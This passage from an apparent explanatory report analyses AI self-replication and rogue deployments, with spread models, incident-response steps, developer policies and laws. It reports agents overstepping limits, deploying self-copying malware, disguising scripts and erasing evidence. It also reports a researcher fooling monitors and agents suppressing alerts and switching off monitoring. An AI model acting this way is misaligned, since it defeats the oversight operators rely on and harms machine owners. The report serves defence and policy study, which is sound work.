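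Their argument is convincing for closed models but much weaker for open-weight ones. No commercial provider would have seen requests from the worm that Guan and colleagues built. Even with closed models, the owner of an infected machine may struggle to identify the traffic. Canale and Soulis found that when a provider used a network shared with other services, their detector could identify a connection only for the one to five minutes that Windows stored the provider's name. An infected machine can also send its requests through a relay whose address has no obvious link to AI. The provider can see the requests more easily and should alert a customer whose key is suddenly used from somewhere new.

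#### Starting an unsanctioned copy in the same data centre

A rogue internal deployment still needs GPUs, so the operator can look for one by comparing the GPU time the hardware delivered with the time approved jobs should have used.

The operator has to match each GPU to a job, because comparing totals isn't precise enough. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, a small model running on one GPU takes up 0.01% of capacity, far less than the normal variation from failed and restarted jobs. The measurements should also come from outside the machine, for example from its power supply, because the ShadowRay attackers made a busy GPU appear idle on the cluster's own dashboard.

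### Self-copying scripts in Anthropic's experiment

Agents can also write smaller programs that copy themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents did this without being asked. Three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite a piece of server software in a different programming language. They shared the server but did not know about each other at first. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

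The agents quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and stopping the others' programs, and deployed what Anthropic calls self-replicating malware. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic reports no attempt to copy weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would try to replicate itself. But it shows that self-copying code can result from an ordinary conflict between tasks, so defenders who find such code can't assume it came from an outside attacker.

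Some agents gave their scripts harmless-looking names or made them appear to belong to another agent, so a detector that relies on program names would have missed them. In many runs that ended in a truce, the agents cleaned up their malicious code. That was good behaviour, but on a real server it could have removed evidence before anyone examined it. This is another reason to store logs on a separate system.

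Other experiments in the same study suggest that agents running on one model may be easier to recognise as a group. In one, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. If replicas are this similar, a defender who finds one could search other machines for the same file names and settings. Palisade's replicas differed in these details, although its runs also used different models and prompts. The search takes little effort, but finding nothing would not prove there are no other copies.

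### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

A developer's own agents have advantages that an outside attacker lacks, such as valid logins and access to GPUs. In early 2026, METR studied what the most capable internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could do with them. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

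METR found that AI agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, mostly to finish those tasks. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Extra computing power can help an agent complete a task and get its user's approval, as Wiblin (2026) explains in a video about the findings.

A METR researcher also tested Anthropic's monitoring by spending three weeks at the company playing the part of a misaligned Claude, and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because those models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes. The best internal models did little better than chance when METR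 asked them to tell effective plans for evading the monitors from ineffective ones.

The agent monitoring did not cover some long-running cloud jobs, which left room for roughly one copy of a frontier model. Anthropic has been fixing such problems as people find them. The researcher thought the monitoring could easily miss any single rogue action, but would catch within days, or at most weeks, a model that kept taking such actions, because each one adds a small chance of detection.

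Wiblin points out that a rogue agent would have to avoid leaving suspicious traces in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, and that these would all have to be consistent with one another in an investigation. A company can look for discrepancies by regularly checking its cloud bill against its list of approved jobs, even when no monitor has raised an alarm.

METR's reassurance about large deployments applies only to the models of early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It also holds only if the company acts on what it finds, which OpenAI failed to do after its alert of 27 June.

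An investigation can also miss part of the evidence. For its July review of hacking tests, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of them, including a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Evidence of that incident had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A separate list of every test run would have let reviewers check whether the first search had covered them all.

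## How fast must copies be found and removed to stop them spreading?

An outbreak ends if defenders remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves. Epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, R. For AI systems, R is the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. The population grows if R is above 1 and eventually dies out if R is below 1.

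### The reproduction number

A simple version has four terms:

R = p × s × L / t

- p is the success rate of an attempt on a usable target
- s is the share of attempts that meet a usable target, meaning a machine that the agent can reach and break into and that can run the model
- L is how long a copy survives
- t is the time each attempt takes

A copy makes L / t attempts in its lifetime, and a fraction p × s of them succeed. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and p is 0.33, the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's tests. Suppose a copy also survives for 10 days, the median time companies took to detect an intrusion in the 2024 figures Air and colleagues cite. The copy then makes 240 attempts, and R is about 79 if every target is usable and about 0.8 if only 1 in 100 is.

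Even then, an escaped copy can spread to other machines. With an R of 0.8, one escaped copy leads on average to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 copies in total, counting the first.

Setting R to 1 and solving for L gives the longest average time that defenders can let a copy survive. The table shows this limit for one-hour attempts, at Qwen's success rate and at the 81% that Claude Opus 4.6 reached when it installed Qwen.

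| Usable targets | p = 0.33 | p = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 hours | 74 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 30 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 12.6 days | 5.1 days |

The last row probably underestimates R, because the formula assumes that every attempt takes a full hour, even on a useless target. An agent could often tell quickly that a machine has no GPU or no open port. If it needs one minute to reject each unsuitable machine, 99 rejections and one full attempt take about 2.65 hours instead of 100. With a survival time of 10 days, R is then about 30 instead of 0.8. The scarcity of GPU hosts offers much less protection if agents can recognise them quickly, and nobody has measured how long that search takes on the internet.

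For a slow replicator, the doubling time is an easier starting point. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days when nobody removes any. Over three days, 100 copies become 200, but the average number running is about 144, because the new copies also replicate. Each copy therefore makes a new one every 4.3 days on average (3 ÷ ln 2). To stop the growth, defenders must remove copies within about 4.3 days on average, or roughly a fifth of them every day.

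### Reported speeds and undetected intrusions

The last two columns of this table follow from the reported speeds by the same calculation.

| Case | Reported speed | Doubling time | Longest average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's simulator | 13,000 copies in 12 hours | 53 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Toronto worm | Half of 33 machines in about five days | About 30 hours | About 43 hours |
| Anthropic's slow replicator | "Doubling time of days"; here 3 days | 3 days | 4.3 days |

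Palisade's figure is an upper limit. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator chains together Opus's measured copying times and success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. At that pace, after about 16 hours the copies would outnumber the 230,000 exposed Ray servers that Oligo counted, so the supply would soon run short. But Air and colleagues did measure the 30 to 60 minutes that each copy took.

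The Toronto worm was slower because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Guan and colleagues expect the time per target to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient. The worm's doubling time is only a rough equivalent, because the number of infected machines at first grew steadily by about three a day instead of doubling. Anthropic's estimate, which Freedom Bunker quotes, is for a replicator on household devices that does not yet exist. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic thinks such a network could still grow if each device infected enough others, that is, if R exceeded 1.

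Intrusions usually last much longer than any of these limits. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025 the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. If each copy survives 14 days instead of 10, R in the example with 1 usable target in 100 rises from 0.8 to 1.1, which is enough for the outbreak to grow.

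These figures describe human intruders, many of whom tried hard to stay hidden. A replica that fills a GPU and sends out 22 GB should be easier to notice. But the formula uses the average survival time, which a few very long intrusions can push far above the median. The figures also leave out the time between detection and removal. Only 52% of the organisations that Mandiant helped had found the first evidence themselves.

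Response times varied similarly in the AI incidents of 2026. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies Claude broke into didn't notice. Anthropic itself took until August to find a break-in from January. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents within days, but even that would be too slow for a replicator that finds plenty of usable GPU hosts, where the limit is three hours or less. Software has to cut off such a system first, and people can then investigate and clean up.

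### Which defence changes which term

| Term | Defences | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, p | Patching; default-deny egress; allowlists of programs | Copies can try again by another method |
| Usable targets, s | Closed ports; logins; segmentation | Agents can skip unusable machines quickly |
| Survival, L | Monitoring; automatic isolation; time limits on jobs | Nobody watches many of the exposed machines |
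| Time per attempt, t | Egress limits | No effect if the new machine downloads a public model |

Because the terms multiply, several moderate defences can together achieve what none could alone. In the example with an R of 79, a 10 Mbit/s cap on outbound traffic adds about five hours to each transfer of the 22 GB model. If every attempt then takes six hours, R falls to about 13. If segmentation also leaves only 1 target in 20 usable, R falls to about 0.7. The Toronto network had no segmentation, so every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case.

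Patching lowers p less than it used to. Kutscher estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch comes out. An owner who installs every patch on the first day can still have a machine compromised, so stopping the spread depends more on the other terms.

An operator that lets agents start other agents on its own systems can also cap the total number ever started. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) models this spread as a branching process, in which each agent starts a random number of others. If each agent asks to start four others, the population can keep growing even when the operator refuses most requests, as long as it approves more than one in four. In simulations where each agent started two others on average, the population reached 100,000 agents, the threshold for escape, 90% of the time. A cap of 4,096 agents contained it in every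 trial.

When each agent started three new ones, escaping populations reached 100,000 agents in a median of 11 generations. Tolerating an outbreak ten times as large would give the defender only about two more generations. A cloud provider or cluster operator can use a quota to cap the total number of agents started, but nobody can impose such a cap on machines scattered across other people's networks.

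### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the supply of targets never changes. In a real outbreak, s falls as copies take the easiest machines and begin to compete for the rest, which may be why the Toronto worm's growth never looked exponential. Defenders can accidentally add to the supply if they clean a machine without fixing the flaw, because a surviving copy can then take it again.

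An average also leaves out large differences between machines. A captured laptop and a captured Ray cluster with a thousand machines each count as one success, but the cluster could run far more copies. The copies could also differ from one another. Anthropic's worst case, quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, is a swarm of different models that use different hardware and spread in different ways. Each model would have its own R, so a defence that stops one might leave another spreading.

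Collaboration between copies is a more fundamental problem. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of N agents that attack together. In one interval, the population changes by about

N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

where p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents that a success adds for each existing one, and μ is the share of agents lost. The population grows when p(N) is above μ ÷ κ. If agents work alone, their success rate doesn't depend on N, so only their individual ability matters. If working together raises the success rate, there can be a critical population size, below which the group shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

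Suppose, with invented numbers, that every two successes add one agent (κ = 0.5) and a tenth of the agents disappear in each interval. The population then grows only if the success rate exceeds 20%. Fifty agents with a 10% success rate gain 2.5 agents and lose 5. Five hundred with a 30% success rate gain 75 and lose 50, though no single agent is more capable. A test with a few agents could therefore find an R below 1 even if a larger group would grow. Crawley and Tanaka propose testing gradually larger populations in controlled environments to estimate the critical size, and repeating this for each new generation of models.

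This is offered as a toy theory, not a prediction. It assumes that targets don't run out and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, and both assumptions favour growth. Still, hundreds of OpenAI agents shared their discoveries on a message board, which is a good reason to take collaboration seriously. If the theory is roughly right, removing many copies at once would work better than removing the same number over several weeks, because a group pushed below the critical size would keep shrinking. Cutting the links between copies would help for the same reason.

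### The order of the response

A team that finds a replica has to stop it spreading before it learns everything about it. A sensible order is:

1. Cut egress for the whole network segment, at a firewall that the agent cannot control. Include traffic to other internal machines.
2. Isolate every machine known to have a copy, all at the same time, but leave them switched on.
3. Revoke every credential those machines held, including API keys, and end any open sessions.
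4. Preserve the evidence by copying memory, disks and logs to a separate system.
5. Rebuild the machines from clean images, and fix the original flaw before reconnecting them.
6. Search for other copies, and return to the first step if one turns up.

Teams that deal with human intruders sometimes watch quietly until they know the full extent of a break-in, so they can remove everything at once. Waiting is risky with a system that copies itself in an hour. Blocking outbound traffic first lets the team investigate with much less risk, since existing copies may keep running but can no longer send weights or commands out of the network segment.

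Isolating machines one at a time works badly against a worm like Toronto's. Guan and colleagues note that surviving copies could reinfect machines that defenders had already cleaned. At the worm's early pace of about three machines a day, the number of infected machines would still grow if a team cleaned two a day.

Revoking credentials has to follow quickly because the copies share what they find. Changing passwords is not enough. Kutscher describes attackers who steal long-lived access tokens and session cookies, which can let them in without a password. If an agent runs on a commercial model, revoking its API key also cuts it off from the model. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses such agents, which copy their instructions and memory but by default don't control a model. Without a working key, a copy is just a folder of inactive files until it gets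 another key or access to an open inference server.

Evidence comes fourth in the list, but the earlier steps must not destroy it. Switching a machine off erases its memory, which may hold the best clues to where the other copies are: the agent's prompt, its list of targets and the passwords it has collected. Old logs matter too, but Kutscher points out that many organisations keep them for only 90 days, so after a 400-day intrusion they can no longer see how the attacker got in.

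Rebuilding a compromised machine is safer than cleaning it because an intruder may have left a way back in. BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up, and OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in a cache. Backups need protection before an incident because ransomware groups now deliberately destroy them. Kutscher recommends keeping them outside the company's main login system, in storage that nobody can alter.

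In the final search, responders can look for the kinds of traces the first copy left. The Toronto worm added its own login keys to machines, reused passwords and connected to its other copies through unusual ports. A worm built to hide might leave none of these traces, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no copies remain. The egress block should stay in place for some time afterwards.

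### Acting across borders and cloud providers

Palisade's chain of four machines ran through three cloud companies in four countries. According to The Decoder, Palisade wrote that the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved within a region, but that anyone trying to shut it down would face a "jurisdictional nightmare." A chain growing as fast as Palisade's could add 26 more machines while one provider spent a day checking a request.

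| Who | What they can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | Isolate and rebuild it | Only their own machines |
| Cloud provider | Switch off machines and suspend accounts in all its regions | Only its own customers |
| Model provider | Revoke API keys worldwide | No power over open-weight models |
| Code and model sites | Remove files and accounts | Attackers can open new accounts |
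| Internet provider | Warn or disconnect a customer | May not be able to identify a replica |
| Police and courts | Seize servers; order companies to act | Need partners in other countries |

Companies can usually act faster than governments, because their terms of service apply in every country where they operate. But attackers can return quickly. Those behind ShadowRay opened a new GitHub account within two hours of losing the old one. Police often shut down a botnet by seizing the servers that control it. This would work poorly against AI copies that can each act alone, so police would have to ask many owners and providers to remove copies at about the same time. Providers could prepare by agreeing in advance whom to contact at night, what evidence they need and how quickly they will suspend a machine.

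### Could anyone shut down a scattered population?

According to Air and colleagues, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. They add that once an agent has left its original machines and started copying itself, there is "no single off switch", only a growing population of copies that nobody owns. Each of Palisade's copies had its own weights and inference server, so it did not depend on the machine that made it.

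Anthropic said that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off. Zhengxiong Li made the same point in the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, for systems that do not depend on a central service. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic advises hardening systems and preparing for a world where replicators are "here to stay".

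The main evidence on the other side suggests that such a population might not be able to establish itself at all. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that in December 2025 AISI judged models unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain computers and keep access to them. The 2026 experiments have weakened that objection for undefended machines, but not for defended ones.

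Michael Bailey, who has studied worms and botnets at Georgia Tech and elsewhere since the early 2000s, told Bonifacic that he expects self-replicating models to become real but doubts they will do much that is new. The Mirai botnet already spread across many types of device in 2016, though people had to adapt it to each new chip design. AI could do that work, which he thinks would change the economics between attackers and defenders more than the nature of the attack.

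Defenders can stop the population of copies from growing without finding every one, as long as they keep R below 1. Probably nobody could find every copy of a widely scattered open-weight model. The last few might run on forgotten machines for years, and anyone with the files could start the spread again. Keeping R below 1 therefore takes continuing effort, much like controlling ordinary malware, and each improvement in small models makes it harder by raising p or shortening t. Anthropic expects slow replicators to be an early sign of faster ones, so defenders may be able to measure these terms in a real outbreak while they still have days to respond.

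## What do developers' policies and the law require?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's safety policy now requires stronger security just because a model can copy itself, though both companies once treated that ability as a threshold for safeguards. They still protect their model weights, but mainly because someone could use a model to make weapons or attack computers. Laws in the EU and California put security duties on developers of the largest models and require much less of owners of GPU machines.

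### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy matches dangerous abilities with protections. The first version, from September 2023, tied "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the ASL-3 safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the first version aimed at "containment", which covered both a model exfiltrating itself and someone stealing it.

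In October 2024 Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but ASL-3 would not apply automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3.

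Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, has four thresholds, none about replication. For each one, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
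| Help with new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND's fourth level |
| Misaligned AI with wide access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Restricted access, code review and monitoring |
| Automation of research, including AI research | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work | Roughly RAND's fourth level, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

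A self-copying model could fall under the third threshold only if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. An agent that started an extra copy of itself to finish a task would probably not meet that description.

Anthropic does not promise to follow the last column if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the column is meant to describe what safety requires, so by Anthropic's own account anything less is not enough. He calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic's board can change the policy. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review, which checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether they worked.

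The choice of threshold also affects which attackers the security has to stop. Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of the ASL-3 security standard. It reasoned that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards is more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. That reasoning makes sense for weapons but less sense for self-replication, because an agent with an insider's access needs to get the weights out only once.

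Some security measures meant to catch thieves would also catch an AI agent. The ASL-3 measures that Anthropic planned in October 2024 included decoys, such as fake model weights that no legitimate user has a reason to open (Anthropic, 2026).

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them requires tighter security controls. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

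OpenAI used to place replication in a fourth area, model autonomy. Since April 2025 it has treated replication as a research category, which it studies without setting a threshold. A risk can qualify for a threshold only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI judged that its account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough, but said replication could qualify later.

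OpenAI's framework defines this research category narrowly. It covers a model that survives, replicates and gathers resources in a way that causes severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It excludes cases that depend on an ability OpenAI already tracks. An agent that hacks its way onto a GPU server therefore counts mainly as a cybersecurity risk, which leaves the research category with agents that spread by other means, such as renting machines.

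In practice, cyber risk now triggers the controls that would also block replication. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, described the response. OpenAI now required the strictest security, including stronger sandboxes and separation from the internet, for work with Astra and all other cyber-related work. It had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run.

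These controls are expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. A company is more likely to keep paying for that if a written policy requires it, but OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework did not describe these controls in such detail. A forum post on that version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called for OpenAI to name the attackers it planned to withstand and to make the weights hard to download, even for staff.

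OpenAI has said it will revise the framework. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, the company had a similar rule for its research systems. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. Each job has an ID number, and the inference server checks with a central service, Control Room, that the job may continue. After a job is ordered to stop, its model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds.

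This should make it harder for an unauthorised harness to use OpenAI's regular inference servers, unless the harness uses an approved job's number. It would not stop an agent that started its own inference server on the company's GPUs, because that server would not need Control Room's permission.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. Its first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The September 2025 revision had no such threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026, it introduced tracked capability levels in certain domains.

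### Should replication be a threshold again?

Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI moved replication out of their thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and that within about a year Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in most of Palisade's runs. They write that replication "no longer gates releases" at OpenAI since the change.

These results weaken OpenAI's reasoning more than Anthropic's. Researchers can now measure replication from start to finish, and the harm from a population of copies with no off switch would be hard to undo. It is less clear that the harm would be as severe as OpenAI's definition requires, since nobody has shown an agent spreading through well-defended networks. Anthropic claimed that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify ASL-3, and an agent breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server doesn't refute that.

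ASL-3 would also do little to prevent what Palisade tested. Claude installed Qwen, so tighter security around Claude's own weights would have made no difference. A more useful threshold would trigger limits on agent actions such as starting programs on GPUs, opening sessions on other machines or downloading models. It would still bind only the developer that adopted it, and a person who wants a worm can use an open-weight model from a developer with no such policy.

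### Laws on model security

According to GovAI, the developers' policies served as a foundation for laws in the EU, California and New York. Unlike the policies, these laws have penalties.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, on similar terms to California's |
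| Duty on security | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Publish and follow a similar framework |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General |
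| In force | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

#### The EU

EU law comes closest to addressing self-replication directly. The preamble to the AI Act names models "making copies of themselves" as a possible systemic risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet its duties under the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act.

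The Code treats the model as a possible insider. Its measures against insiders cover self-exfiltration and sabotage by models, and include sandboxes and staff background checks. It also recommends hardening interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. Developers must report a serious security breach, including a self-exfiltration, to the AI Office within five days.

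The Code's security measures require a signatory to protect a model's weights only until it publishes them, and they exempt a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. The Code's strongest controls on weights therefore do not apply to open-weight models, which are the most likely to end up in a worm.

#### California and New York

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A large developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, whether the threat comes from inside or outside the company. It must also explain how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. The law sets no minimum level of security, but a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

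Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt. If a model copied itself to an outside server without injuring anyone, the incident would have to qualify on other grounds, for instance that the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring and this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's Code does not require death or injury for self-exfiltration to count.

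New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with changes that brought it close to California's law. The act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments while assuring the public of strict control and constant oversight, and ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

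OpenAI's own technical report supports the last point, as it says staff had seen agents misusing the package mirror in May and June. The other claims are harder for outsiders to judge. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's October finding that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

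OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem since the incident. Anthropic's disclosures show that other laboratories had similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its oversight.

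California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted only 80 incidents, once per defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders to end the practices. Those orders matter more for security, because they could turn isolated test environments and live monitoring from company policy into a legal duty, though only for OpenAI.

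### GPU machines outside these rules

Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four machines in Palisade's test, is probably too small for these laws to cover. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token, so a 27-billion-parameter model would reach the EU's threshold after training on about 62 trillion tokens, and California's after about 620 trillion. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but a model this size could still stay well below California's threshold.

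Even if these laws covered the model's developer, they would not cover the owner of the machine where a replica runs. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a GPU large enough for this model costs $1–2 an hour. Running a model that someone else trained does not make the tenant or the cloud company a developer under these laws.

In the EU, the NIS2 Directive requires most medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre providers to manage security risks and to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. National authorities enforce these rules, which cover break-ins whatever their cause but do not require providers to look for unapproved inference servers or cap outbound traffic.

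A small company, a research group or a person with a gaming computer often has even fewer obligations. Data-protection law may require them to secure personal data, and a contract may require more. Computer-crime law prohibits breaking into their machines but generally doesn't require them to secure those machines. The three-day deadline for fixing the flaw in Ray applied only to federal agencies, not to private owners of Ray clusters.
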